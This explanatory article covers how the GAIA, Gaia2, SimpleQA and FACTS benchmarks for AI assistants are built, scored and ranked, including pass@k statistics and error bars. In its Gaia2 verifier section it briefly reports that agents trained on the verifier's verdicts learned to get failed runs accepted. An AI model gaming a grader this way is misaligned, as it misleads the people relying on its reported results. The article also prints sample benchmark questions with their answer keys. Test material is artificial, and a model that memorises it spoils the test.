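# Benchmarks for general AI assistants: what GAIA, SimpleQA and FACTS measure, and how leaderboards shape agent design

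## What these benchmarks are and how to read a score

Benchmarks for general AI assistants are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Researchers give a set to several AI systems and compare how many answers each gets right. Three widely used examples are GAIA, which a team from Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT published in 2023; SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024; and FACTS, a suite of four tests that Google published in 2025. A GAIA question may ask for a number that takes several web pages and some arithmetic to find. SimpleQA asks for single facts, such as who received a certain award in 2010. FACTS tests whether answers are accurate when the system works from a document, an image, a search engine or only its own memory.

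### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, using numerical weights that its developers set by training it on a very large body of text. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state from those weights without looking anything up. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop where it can call tools and use the results to choose its next step. A tool call is a piece of the model's output, such as a search query or a few lines of code, written in an agreed format. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input. The prompts, tools and control code around the model are its scaffold, which some developers call a harness.

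*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) includes a short example in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was given an Excel file of a fast-food chain's sales and asked for the total from food, excluding drinks. Its only tool was a code interpreter that runs Python programs. GPT-4 used it first to open the file, then to add up the columns for burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries and ice cream, leaving out soda. It correctly answered $89,706.00. GPT-4 had been prompted to end with the words "FINAL ANSWER" and a number or a few words, so that a program could find and check the answer.

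GPT-4 could not have read the file without the code interpreter, so a score on such a question measures the model and the scaffold together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point about agent tests in general.

### From answers to a ranking

A benchmark needs a question set, an answer key and a scorer, which compares each answer with the key. GAIA's questions have one short correct answer each, so its scorer is a small program. It uses quasi-exact match, which means it removes minor differences in how numbers, strings and lists are written, then checks whether the answer matches the key exactly. This method fails for responses several sentences long, so benchmark makers score those with a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers.

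Judge models tolerate different wordings, but they also make mistakes. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, compared two automatic scorers with human labels on 450 agent runs. A judge model alone agreed with the human labels 72% of the time, while a scorer that combined exact checks with a judge model agreed 98% of the time. Some papers also replace the scorer supplied by a benchmark's makers. *BrowseMaster* (2025) graded GAIA answers with GPT-4o, a judge model, so its GAIA figures were measured differently from those produced by the official program.

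Benchmark makers often split the questions into two sets. The validation set has public answers, so developers can use it to find out what their agent gets wrong. The organisers withhold the answers to the private test set and use them to score systems, which a leaderboard then ranks. Mialon and colleagues wrote 466 questions for GAIA, released answers to 166 and withheld the other 300. Later papers count slightly differently; *SCOPE* (2025), for instance, gives 165 and 301.

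A "GAIA score" can refer to either set of questions. GAIA's official leaderboard has a test set with private answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a separate ranking that also lists what each run cost, uses the 165 public questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its GAIA figures from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, so the report's headline figure, 74.5% in September 2025, measures performance on questions whose answers developers could already see.

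### Two families of test

GAIA, its successor Gaia2, and BrowseComp test how well an agent uses tools to find or compute an answer. SimpleQA, its cleaned-up version SimpleQA Verified, and FACTS test factual accuracy. Some of the factual accuracy tests are closed-book, meaning the model gets no tools or documents and must answer from what it learned in training.

Whether a model may use tools can affect its score more than the questions do. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models without tools. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% of the questions correctly. With tools, performance on the same questions was nearly perfect. Mialon and colleagues, however, found that GPT-4 without tools solved some GAIA questions for which human annotators had browsed the web, mostly because it had memorised the pieces of information the answer required. One of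 the four FACTS tests belongs partly to both families, since it measures factual accuracy but gives every model a search engine.

| Benchmark | Year | Maker | Items | Tools allowed | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 2023 | Meta, Hugging Face, AutoGPT | 466 | Any | Quasi-exact match |
| Gaia2 | 2025 | Meta | 1,120 scenarios, 800 of them unique | 101 tools in simulated phone apps | Exact checks plus a judge model |
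| SimpleQA | 2024 | OpenAI | 4,326 | None, by convention | Judge model |
| SimpleQA Verified | 2025 | Google | 1,000 | None | Judge model |
| FACTS | 2025 | Google | Multimodal 1,522; Parametric 2,104; Search 1,884; plus Grounding | Web search, in the Search test only | Judge models |
| BrowseComp | 2025 | OpenAI | 1,266 | Web browsing | Judge model |

The year for Gaia2 is that of *ARE* (2025), which first presented it. The FACTS counts come from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), and the BrowseComp count comes from *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025). BrowseComp's makers aimed for questions that are hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers.

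### One attempt, several attempts and votes

The same agent can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Language models usually pick each fragment of text partly at random, and a live web search can return different pages on different days. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats correctness on GAIA as inherently random from run to run, because agents retrieve live results and chain many steps together. Mialon and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic in describing GAIA as robust to the randomness of text generation because only the final answer counts. Results on a different benchmark show how large the effect can be. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) had agents attempt 507 business tasks 20 times each, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 44 of the tasks every time, 386 on some runs but not others, and 77 never.

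Researchers score repeated runs in several ways. Pass@1 is the share of questions that an agent answers correctly in one attempt, often averaged over several runs. Pass@k is the share that it answers correctly in at least one of k attempts. Under majority voting, the system makes several attempts, or runs several agents, and submits the most common answer. *Eliza* (2025) did this on GAIA with three agents.

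Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success on every question and its attempts are independent. Then:

- its pass@1 is 70%;
- its pass@3 is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%;
- a vote among three attempts, where at least two must be correct, scores 78.4%;
- the chance that all three attempts are correct is 0.7³, or 34.3%.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the same 70% to contrast pass@3 with pass^k, the last of these measures. All four numbers describe one agent, so a leaderboard that mixed them would rank the same agent differently depending on which number it used.

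Pass@k differs from the others because it relies on the answer key to tell whether any of the k answers is right. A programmer with automatic tests can check this, but a person who asks an assistant for a fact they don't know usually can't. Majority voting needs no key and produces one answer, so it is fair to submit to a leaderboard. But it adds to the scaffold, and three attempts cost about three times as much as one.

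There is no general way to convert one measure into another. The 97.3% above holds only if every question is equally hard for the agent. If an agent always solves the same 70% of questions and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@3 are both 70%. Rankings can also change with the measure. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.89%, but succeeded in all 20 attempts only an estimated 17.60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 led on that stricter measure with 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1 and second on the stricter measure.

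Estimating pass@k takes some care. Making exactly k attempts and checking for a success gives a noisy result. The usual method is to make a larger number of attempts N, count the successes c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. With four successes in ten attempts, pass@3 comes to 1 − 20/120, about 83%, while pass@1 is 40%. Averaging these values over the questions gives the benchmark's score.

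A wide gap between pass@1 and pass@k means that the agent can find solutions, but not consistently. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the agent would achieve after more training. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) usually raises pass@1 and can lower pass@k, because the model stops trying unlikely routes that occasionally work. The metric a paper names may also differ from the one it reports. For example, *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) names Pass@N as its main metric for GAIA but reports average Pass@1 unless it states otherwise.

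### How much of a score is chance

Even a plain pass@1 score is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes thinking of a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have written. The score on the whole pool is the quantity of interest, and the standard error gives the typical size of the gap between that and the observed score. If a system answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

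√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 50% on GAIA's 165 public questions has a standard error of √(0.25/165), or about 3.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 42% to 58%. The same score on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions would have a standard error of about 0.8 points.

Comparing two agents combines the uncertainty in both scores. If each scores around 50% on 165 questions and nothing else is known, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 points, so the gap must be nearly 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Miller recommends a paired comparison instead, which uses the difference between the two agents' results on each question. The same questions tend to be hard for different agents, and pairing removes that shared variation. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the required gap falls to about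 7.6 points.

Many published gaps are much smaller. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, two Anthropic models in the same scaffold, Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 64.8% and 64.2% on GAIA, a difference of one question out of 165. The runs cost $666 and $122 respectively. The problem extends beyond GAIA. In a re-analysis of a public comparison of several models, *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

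Repeated runs make a score more precise, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third. More repeats can cut it by at most two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions happen to be in the benchmark. Related questions also add uncertainty. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple one.

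The formula also assumes that the answer key is right and that the agent has not seen it. A wrong or leaked key shifts the score without widening the confidence interval.

### What a higher score could mean

Validity is how well a score supports a claim about ability, so it depends on the claim as much as on the test. A score of 55% on SimpleQA Verified is decent evidence about how well a model recalls obscure facts, but it tells you very little about an assistant that can search the web. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, leaves open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long responses with many facts.

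Mialon and colleagues claim that a rise in accuracy on GAIA reflects real progress in the system. According to Stanford HAI, accuracy rose from about 20% in January 2025 to 74.5% that September, against 92% for humans. A higher score could reflect a better assistant, a better scaffold, or a better fit to the test. A better assistant would also do better on similar work outside any benchmark. With a better scaffold, the gain may come from a new search tool or file reader and have little to do with the model. A better fit to the test raises the score without improving performance on comparable tasks elsewhere. Stanford HAI describe a suspected case of this on Arena, a site that ranks models by human votes, where a high position may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

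Benchmark makers can narrow down the possible causes by holding something constant. GAIA lets developers use any scaffold, so its scores mix all three. Froger and colleagues ran every model on Gaia2 in one simple scaffold. They also tried a version that could make several tool calls at once. It saved time but did not raise accuracy, so the differences they report probably come from the models. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran 14 models in two scaffolds. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 58.2% on GAIA in one scaffold with reasoning set to low and 55.8% in the other with it set to high. This doesn't show that the first scaffold is better, because the reasoning settings differ and a gap of 2.4 points on 165 questions is less than one standard error.

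## GAIA and Gaia2: tasks that require tools

### GAIA's design goals

In 2023, many AI test makers were looking for material that people find hard, such as professional exams in law and medicine. Language models quickly caught up with people on such tests. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which people without specialist training score 34.5%. For GAIA, Mialon and colleagues instead wanted questions that an ordinary adult with a computer could answer, but only by getting a long series of small steps right. They compare the idea to proof of work in computing, where a puzzle takes a lot of effort to solve and almost none to check.

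GAIA is also designed so that people can read an agent's record of its work and see where it went wrong, which is easier when the task is easy to understand. It requires answers that do not appear in plain text on the internet, to make memorisation less useful, and each question must have a single short answer, to keep scoring automatic.

### One question, step by step

One of GAIA's published examples starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts, one much smaller than the other. NASA recruits astronauts in numbered groups. The task is to find which member of the smaller astronaut's group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, leaving out anyone who never flew, and to give that person's surname and time in minutes. A solver could proceed like this:

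1. Find the picture for that date. This takes a web browser or a search tool.
2. Identify the smaller astronaut. Alan Bean is standing on the Moon, and Pete Conrad, who is taking the photograph, appears as a reflection in Bean's visor. This takes a model that can interpret images, or a careful reading of the caption.
3. Look up Conrad's group. He belonged to NASA Astronaut Group 2, nine pilots whom NASA selected in 1962.
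4. Look up the time in space of all nine. Elliot See died in a plane crash before his first mission, so he drops out.
5. Compare the other eight. Ed White has the lowest total, with one flight of 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes.
6. Convert to minutes, by hand or with a code interpreter: 4 × 1,440 + 60 + 56 = 5,876.
7. Write the answer in the required format. The key is "White; 5876".

No single step is difficult, but GAIA gives no partial credit, so one early mistake can lose the whole question. An agent that mistakes Bean for the smaller astronaut will search the wrong group and answer incorrectly, even if it does the rest perfectly. If a question needs 12 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it will reach the correct answer only about 54% of the time (0.95¹²).

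The example also shows why many GAIA questions sound unnatural. A real user would be unlikely to specify August 2023 or exclude astronauts who never flew, but Mialon and colleagues accept such wording so that each question has only one correct answer.

### How people wrote and checked the questions

Mialon and colleagues wrote the first questions themselves and gave them as examples to paid annotators from Surge AI, a data-labelling company. The annotators had to base each question on a reliable source, such as Wikipedia, or on an attached file, though some questions were self-contained puzzles. Harder questions had to combine several sources. Answers had to stay the same over time, so questions about changing pages often specify a date or version. Partway through, the team began requiring annotators to check a site's robots.txt, the file that lists pages automated visitors should not open.

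Each question writer recorded the answer, the steps, the tools and the time taken. One question asks how many people enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients. Its writer reached the answer, 90, in eight steps and eight minutes, using only a web browser.

Two other annotators then answered each question independently. A question passed if both agreed with the writer, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. The team repaired the remaining questions where possible and dropped the rest. Of 623 drafts, 68% passed unchanged. The rate was 75% for the easiest level and 47% for the hardest. Long questions were therefore much harder to make unambiguous.

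About 424 drafts passed and the finished benchmark has 466 questions, so if the team included all of those drafts, it repaired about 42 others and dropped about 157. This seems to contradict Mialon and colleagues' statement that most disagreements needed only a simple fix. Writing, checking and repairing a question took about two hours of annotators' time, which helps explain why GAIA is so much smaller than MMLU, with its nearly 15,000 questions.

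### The three levels and the human score

GAIA sorts its questions by how much work they took the annotators. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and no more than about five steps. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools. Level 3 questions can require any number of steps and tools. The boundaries are loose, and the clinical trial question is in Level 1 despite its eight steps. Still, people took longer and made more mistakes at higher levels, and the first AI systems also did worse.

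The human score of 92% comes from the checking round, in which two checkers answered each question. It is the share of their answers that were correct, counting only the questions that passed. The score is somewhat generous because a question could pass only if at least one of its checkers got it right. It therefore could not have fallen below 50%, and an error rate of 8% means that one checker was wrong on about one question in six. The rule fairly excludes ambiguous questions, which have no right answer, but it also excludes any clear question that both checkers got wrong. The annotators were all based in the United States and most had a university degree, so they do not represent people in general.

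### How the scoring program compares answers

GAIA's instructions set the format of the final answer. Numbers should have no commas or units, text should have no articles or abbreviations, and commas should separate the items in a list, unless the question specifies otherwise. The scoring program, which Hugging Face hosts, uses one of three comparisons, depending on the answer in the key.

If the key is a number, the program deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the answer, then tests whether the two numbers are equal, with no margin for rounding. If the key contains a comma or semicolon, the program treats it as a list. It splits the key and the answer at every comma and semicolon, checks that they have the same number of parts, and compares the parts in order, keeping any other punctuation inside them. Any other key is a string, and the program removes spaces and punctuation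 and converts letters to lowercase before comparing.

These invented cases show what the rules forgive and what they punish:

| Key | Answer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17000 | $17,000 | Right | The program deletes the dollar sign and comma |
| 17000 | 17 thousand | Wrong | The program cannot read the answer as a number |
| seagull | Sea gull. | Right | Spaces, capitals and punctuation do not count |
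| Saint Petersburg | St. Petersburg | Wrong | The program does not expand abbreviations |
| Lima, Quito | lima; quito | Right | Commas and semicolons both separate items |
| Lima, Quito | Lima and Quito | Wrong | Without a separator, the answer is one item |
| Lima, Quito | Quito, Lima | Wrong | The order differs |

A person would accept all seven answers, unless the question had asked for a particular order. The wrong rejections are partly deliberate, because an assistant should be able to follow a format, and Mialon and colleagues found that models at the level of GPT-4 follow GAIA's easily.

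The NASA question requires commas as thousands separators, so the proper answer is "White; 5,876". The scoring program splits this into three parts, "White", "5" and "876", and marks it wrong because the published key has only two. The program accepts "White; 5876", which ignores the instruction.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The best system that Mialon and colleagues tested in 2023 was GPT-4 with plugins, add-ons that let it browse the web, read files or run calculations. It scored about 15%. A person chose the plugins they thought would help most with each question, and plugins often changed or disappeared from OpenAI's store. Mialon and colleagues therefore describe the score as an estimate of what GPT-4 could do with good tools, rather than a reproducible result. AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 choose its own tools, scored 14.4% on Level 1 and 0.4% on Level 2. Typing the questions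 into a search engine and reading the first page of results solved 7.4% of Level 1 and nothing at higher levels, which supports the claim that the answers were not easy to find online.

As of 28 July 2026, the top score on GAIA's private test set leaderboard was 93.36%. The entry, dated 3 June, came from CustomGPT.ai and lists four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. An earlier leader from Alibaba Cloud, which Steel.dev lists at 92.36%, also combined several models. The two scores differ by about three questions.

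| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 146 | 245 | 75 |
| Questions with public answers | 53 | 86 | 26 |
| Human score | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| Average human time, in minutes | 6.8 | 10.5 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Top leaderboard entry, June 2026 | 97.85% | 91.82% | 87.76% |

The leading entry scores higher than humans on Level 1 and almost exactly the same on Levels 2 and 3. With about 300 questions, its overall score of 93.36% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which is as large as its lead over the human score, so the result does not establish that it is better than people overall. But the 77-point gap that GAIA first reported has closed.

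GAIA's organisers report only the best run on the leaderboard, although their paper gives averages where possible. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) illustrates how much such a choice can affect a score. A company had reported that its agent, Leni, scored 77.6% on the 165 public questions. When its researchers re-graded 803 stored runs with the official scoring program, they found that this figure mixed different rules. The Level 1 result, 47 correct out of 53, counted the best of three attempts at each question. With one attempt per question, the Level 1 result fell to 44 and the overall score to 75.2%.

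The organisers have closed the ranking on the public questions because it was "no longer informative". Researchers still use those questions because they can score them without submitting anything, and their results are well below the top of the private ranking. *Agent Behavior as Code* (October 2026) reported 76.4% for its best agent. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, reached 78.2% with a system where one model delegates work to others. Since both the agents and the questions differ, we cannot tell from these scores which set is harder.

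### What GAIA leaves out

GAIA scores only the final answer. An agent that guesses correctly, or makes two mistakes that cancel out, gets full credit. Mialon and colleagues considered grading the steps as well but saw no simple way to do it, because many routes lead to the same answer. Including the agent's reasoning in a leaderboard submission is optional. The score also does not show whether a failure came from the system's browser, image reader or reasoning.

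All the questions are in English, and many rely on English web pages. Mialon and colleagues point out that 80% of the world's people do not speak English and that about half of the web is not in English, so GAIA does not measure whether an assistant would be useful in other languages.

GAIA's browsing is also read-only. An agent may have to click through a site, but never has to upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting. Mialon and colleagues left such actions out because testing them on real websites would amount to spamming. GAIA therefore omits a large part of what people would want an assistant to do.

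Web pages change, too. Naming a date in the question helps only while the old version is available. The team expected GAIA to decay as pages vanished and its contents entered training data, and suggested removing broken questions and adding new ones every year.

### Gaia2's simulated phone

Gaia2 replaces the web with a simulated smartphone. Mialon and Thomas Scialom worked on both benchmarks. Gaia2 runs on Agents Research Environments (ARE), Meta's software for building simulated worlds for agents. The phone has 12 apps, such as email, messages, calendar, contacts, shopping and cabs, which agents operate through 101 tools. Each tool either reads information (such as searching the inbox) or writes, meaning it changes something (such as sending an email).

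The phone has ten versions, called universes, each belonging to a different fictional person, such as a retired French physics professor or a Chinese professional athlete. According to *ARE*, Meta's team generated the contents with a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. They started from a short description of the owner and filled the apps in an order that kept them consistent, so that the people in the contacts app also appear in the messages. Each universe holds the equivalent of 400,000 to 800,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), more than many models can handle at once.

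Each task in this world, called a scenario, consists of a starting state, a request from the user and a schedule of events that will happen while the agent works. An event can happen at a fixed time or depend on something else. For example, a reply may arrive one minute after the agent sends a message. In the standard setting, the simulation notifies the agent of new emails, messages and calendar changes but not of less urgent events, such as new products in the shop, which the agent can still find by looking.

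In one example, the user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from the user's mother. The agent sends her a chat message and reports back. The user then asks it to forward the password to the father as soon as it arrives. The agent starts checking the chat app, but the mother replies by email. To succeed, the agent has to react to the email notification, find the password in the email and forward it to the father.

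In Gaia2, the clock keeps running while the agent works. If a model takes 40 seconds to choose its next action, 40 seconds pass on the phone, and events scheduled for that time occur. Froger and colleagues call this asynchronous. In GAIA and most other agent tests, an agent can take any amount of time to think without missing anything. Gaia2's clock does stop between turns, after the agent reports to the user and before the user replies. An agent with nothing to do can call a waiting tool that skips to the next event, so a scenario covering hours can finish in minutes.

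### Seven categories of scenario

Annotators wrote 800 scenarios, 160 in each of five categories. The team made two more categories of 160 by altering a sample of these.

| Category | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Many write actions, sometimes in a set order | Add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger |
| Search | Combining facts from several apps | Find the city where most of the user's friends live |
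| Ambiguity | Noticing that a request is impossible or unclear, and asking | Schedule daily yoga at 6 p.m., when some days may have conflicts |
| Adaptability | Changing a plan when someone responds | Rebook a property viewing if a friend suggests another time |
| Time | Acting at the right moment | Order a cab if no colleague has answered after three minutes |
| Noise | Coping with failing tools and irrelevant events | An Adaptability task with random errors |
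| Agent2Agent | Working through other agents | A Search task in which each app is run by its own agent |

In the Noise category, each tool call has a 10% chance of failing by default, and about ten irrelevant events arrive every minute. In Agent2Agent, the main agent loses direct access to the apps and has to send requests to the agents that control them. Neither change affects the correct solution, so the team could reuse the original answer keys.

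Gaia2's scenarios were checked more thoroughly than GAIA's questions. One annotator wrote the request and a solution, two others solved it without seeing that solution, and a fourth compared all three solutions. The team then ran AI agents on the scenarios. Scenarios the agents always solved were probably too easy, while those they never solved might be impossible or badly specified, and the team found several broken scenarios this way.

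### How the verifier checks actions

Gaia2's verifier checks a series of actions rather than a final answer. The answer key for each scenario lists the shortest set of write actions that completes the task and records which actions depend on others. Read actions do not count, so the agent can take any number of them.

Take the cab example, and suppose that there are two colleagues. The key then contains two messages and, three minutes later, a cab order. The verifier:

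1. counts how often the agent used each write tool, and fails the run if the numbers differ from the key;
2. looks for an agent action to match each action in the key, comparing details such as recipients exactly and using a judge model to decide whether the text of a message is equivalent;
3. checks that the agent sent the messages before it ordered the cab;
4. checks that the cab order came close enough to three minutes after the messages.

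Every action in the key must have a match. When a scenario has several turns, the verifier runs after each one and ends the scenario at the first failure. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same verifier, describes one exception to the counting rule: the agent may send the user one extra message.

The exact checks make the verifier much more reliable. When Meta compared verdicts with human labels, only 53% of the runs accepted by a judge model alone were real successes, compared with 99% of those accepted by the full verifier. The full verifier also accepted 95% of the runs that people had marked as successful. But agents trained with its verdicts as a reward learned to get failed runs accepted, so Meta added another check on whether the agent's messages made sense.

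The verifier accepts only one set of write actions as correct. An agent that uses the Messages app where the key uses Chats will fail, even if the right person gets the right text. An agent that puts an event in the wrong place and then corrects it will normally fail too, because it made extra write calls. *ARE* presents this as an advantage, since a user might care about a mistake even after the agent has fixed it. That seems harsh for a calendar entry, but it is reasonable for a payment or an email.

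### Results on Gaia2

Froger and colleagues ran each model three times per scenario, with a limit of 200 steps. The overall score is the average of the seven categories. The table gives a selection, in percent:

| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent2Agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 42.1 |
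| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 37.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 24.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.1 |
| Grok-4 | 8.8 | 57.5 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
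| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.1 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 |

"High" and "low" are settings for how much a model reasons before it acts. Search is closest to GAIA, and the best model already scored near 80% on it. *ARE* reports that annotators struggled to write Search scenarios that the strongest models could not solve. A good Search score is a poor guide to performance on other kinds of work. Grok-4, for example, came close to Claude 4 Sonnet on Search but got fewer than one in ten Execution scenarios right.

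GPT-5 (high) scored 0% on Time mostly because it was too slow. When the team reran the Time scenarios counting every action as one second, regardless of how long the model took, GPT-5 (high) rose from 0% to 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. Reasoning helps a model on other tasks, but the time it takes led to missed deadlines here. The scaffold also contributed, because it allows only one tool call at a time and some scenarios need several within a few seconds.

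Froger and colleagues report that people could solve all the scenarios but took longer than any of the models. Using a special interface instead of a real phone probably slowed them down.

In the Agent2Agent category, Llama 4 Maverick, a fairly weak model, scored 8.5% when it served as both the main agent and the app agents. Using Claude 4 Sonnet in both roles raised the score to 29.3%. The two arrangements that used one model for the main agent and the other for the app agents scored 16.2% and 18.3%, so a stronger model helped in either role.

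These results describe the models of September 2025. In mid-June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still ranked GPT-5 (high) first. All its entries came from Meta, and none was submitted after 30 September 2025. Wizwand's *General AI Assistant tasks on GAIA 2*, a page that collects published scores, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.7% in December 2025, slightly above GPT-5 (high).

The newest results come from Feng and colleagues, who tested agents in October 2026 on 128 scenarios from the Execution, Search, Adaptability and Time categories. Their own system, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 55.5%, and the same model in a simple loop scored 44.5%. Neither score is comparable to GPT-5 (high)'s official 42.1%, because Feng and colleagues left out three categories, including Agent2Agent, where GPT-5 (high) had done badly. GPT-5 (high) averages 47.3% on the full set of scenarios in the four categories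 they tested. Most of the remaining gap comes from Time, where the newer system scored 28.1%. Without Time, the newer system averages 64.6% and GPT-5 (high) averages 63.1%, a negligible difference for a sample this small.

### What Gaia2 gains and gives up

Gaia2 removes three of the limits that Mialon and colleagues admitted in GAIA. Agents can send emails and book cabs without affecting real people. The phone starts in the same state every time, so a scenario will not break because a web page has disappeared. The verifier checks what the agent did along the way, though it still does not check how the agent searched and reasoned. Gaia2 also tests abilities that GAIA did not, such as meeting a deadline or asking for clarification when a request is unclear.

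Gaia2 is less realistic as a result. A language model wrote the emails and contacts, and *ARE* acknowledges that the more complicated links between apps are missing. Annotators had to keep the agent's messages short and neutral so that the judge model could assess them, and they had to focus on one difficulty at a time. Time scenarios last no more than five minutes. No scenario tests whether an agent can remember a user's habits or carry a project through several days. Gaia2 also leaves out the open web, with its badly designed pages and contradictory sources.

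In 2023 Mialon and colleagues objected to closed environments because tests in them may measure how well an assistant has learned a particular set of tools. The same objection could be made to Gaia2. Froger and colleagues found that different models used its apps in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that familiarity with certain apps did not decide the ranking. But as far as anyone knows, those models had not trained on Gaia2. Since then, *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* has used 458 of the 800 scenarios to train models, keeping 153 for validation and 189 for testing. A model trained this way has had a lot of practice with the same 101 tools, so its score on the remaining scenarios is weaker evidence of how it would cope with an unfamiliar phone.

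Gaia2 also has no private test set, unlike GAIA. Developers report their own scores to its leaderboard and attach records of the runs. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) notes that all 800 scenarios are public, along with the actions that solve them.

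## SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified: short factual questions

SimpleQA tests only a model's memory, whereas a GAIA score also depends on the model's tools and scaffold. One question is which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). OpenAI wanted a harder replacement for older question sets such as TriviaQA (2017), on which models had become too good to tell apart. It kept the answers short because a long response can contain dozens of claims that each need checking.

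Unlike GAIA, SimpleQA also treats a wrong answer differently from a response such as "I don't know." This matters because language models often produce plausible false statements, known as hallucinations, when they could have given that response instead.

### How OpenAI wrote and checked the questions

OpenAI hired people to browse the web and write questions, each with an answer and a link to a page that supports it. Wei and colleagues required every question to have one indisputable answer. Writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right, but they could ask in which city the couple met. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a television series usually names a season. Wei and colleagues banned phrases such as "as of August 2023", which GAIA allowed for this purpose, because they considered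 them contrived.

The questions also had to be hard for OpenAI's models. Writers saw four models' answers to each draft question and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Near the end, the team replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in some easier questions.

SimpleQA's writers kept only questions that at least one of the four models got wrong, so a model's score doesn't show what share of ordinary factual questions it gets right. GPT-4o scored 38.2% on this set. Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude models, which had played no part in the selection, to check that the questions were not hard only for OpenAI's models. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 28.9% right.

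A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer. The team dropped a question if the two answers differed, if the second person thought the answer was disputable or could change, or if the supporting pages all came from one website.

Finally, a third person answered a random sample of 1,000 questions, and the judge model marked 56 of those answers wrong. The team read all 56 and found that 15 were the judge's mistakes and 13 were the third person's. The other 28 were due to faults in the benchmark, so Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty. One asks in which year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at a Canadian fair, and both 2014 and 2015 are correct. Another depends on when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, and History.com and Wikipedia disagree about the date.

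The true error rate is probably higher, because the estimate includes only questions on which the third person disagreed with the answer key. It misses errors that all three people made by relying on the same mistaken page. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

### Three grades and a judge model

SimpleQA gives each response one of three grades. The examples below are for a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst.

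| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole answer and nothing that contradicts it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the answer, even with a hedge | "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" |
| Not attempted | Does not give the whole answer, but contradicts nothing | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

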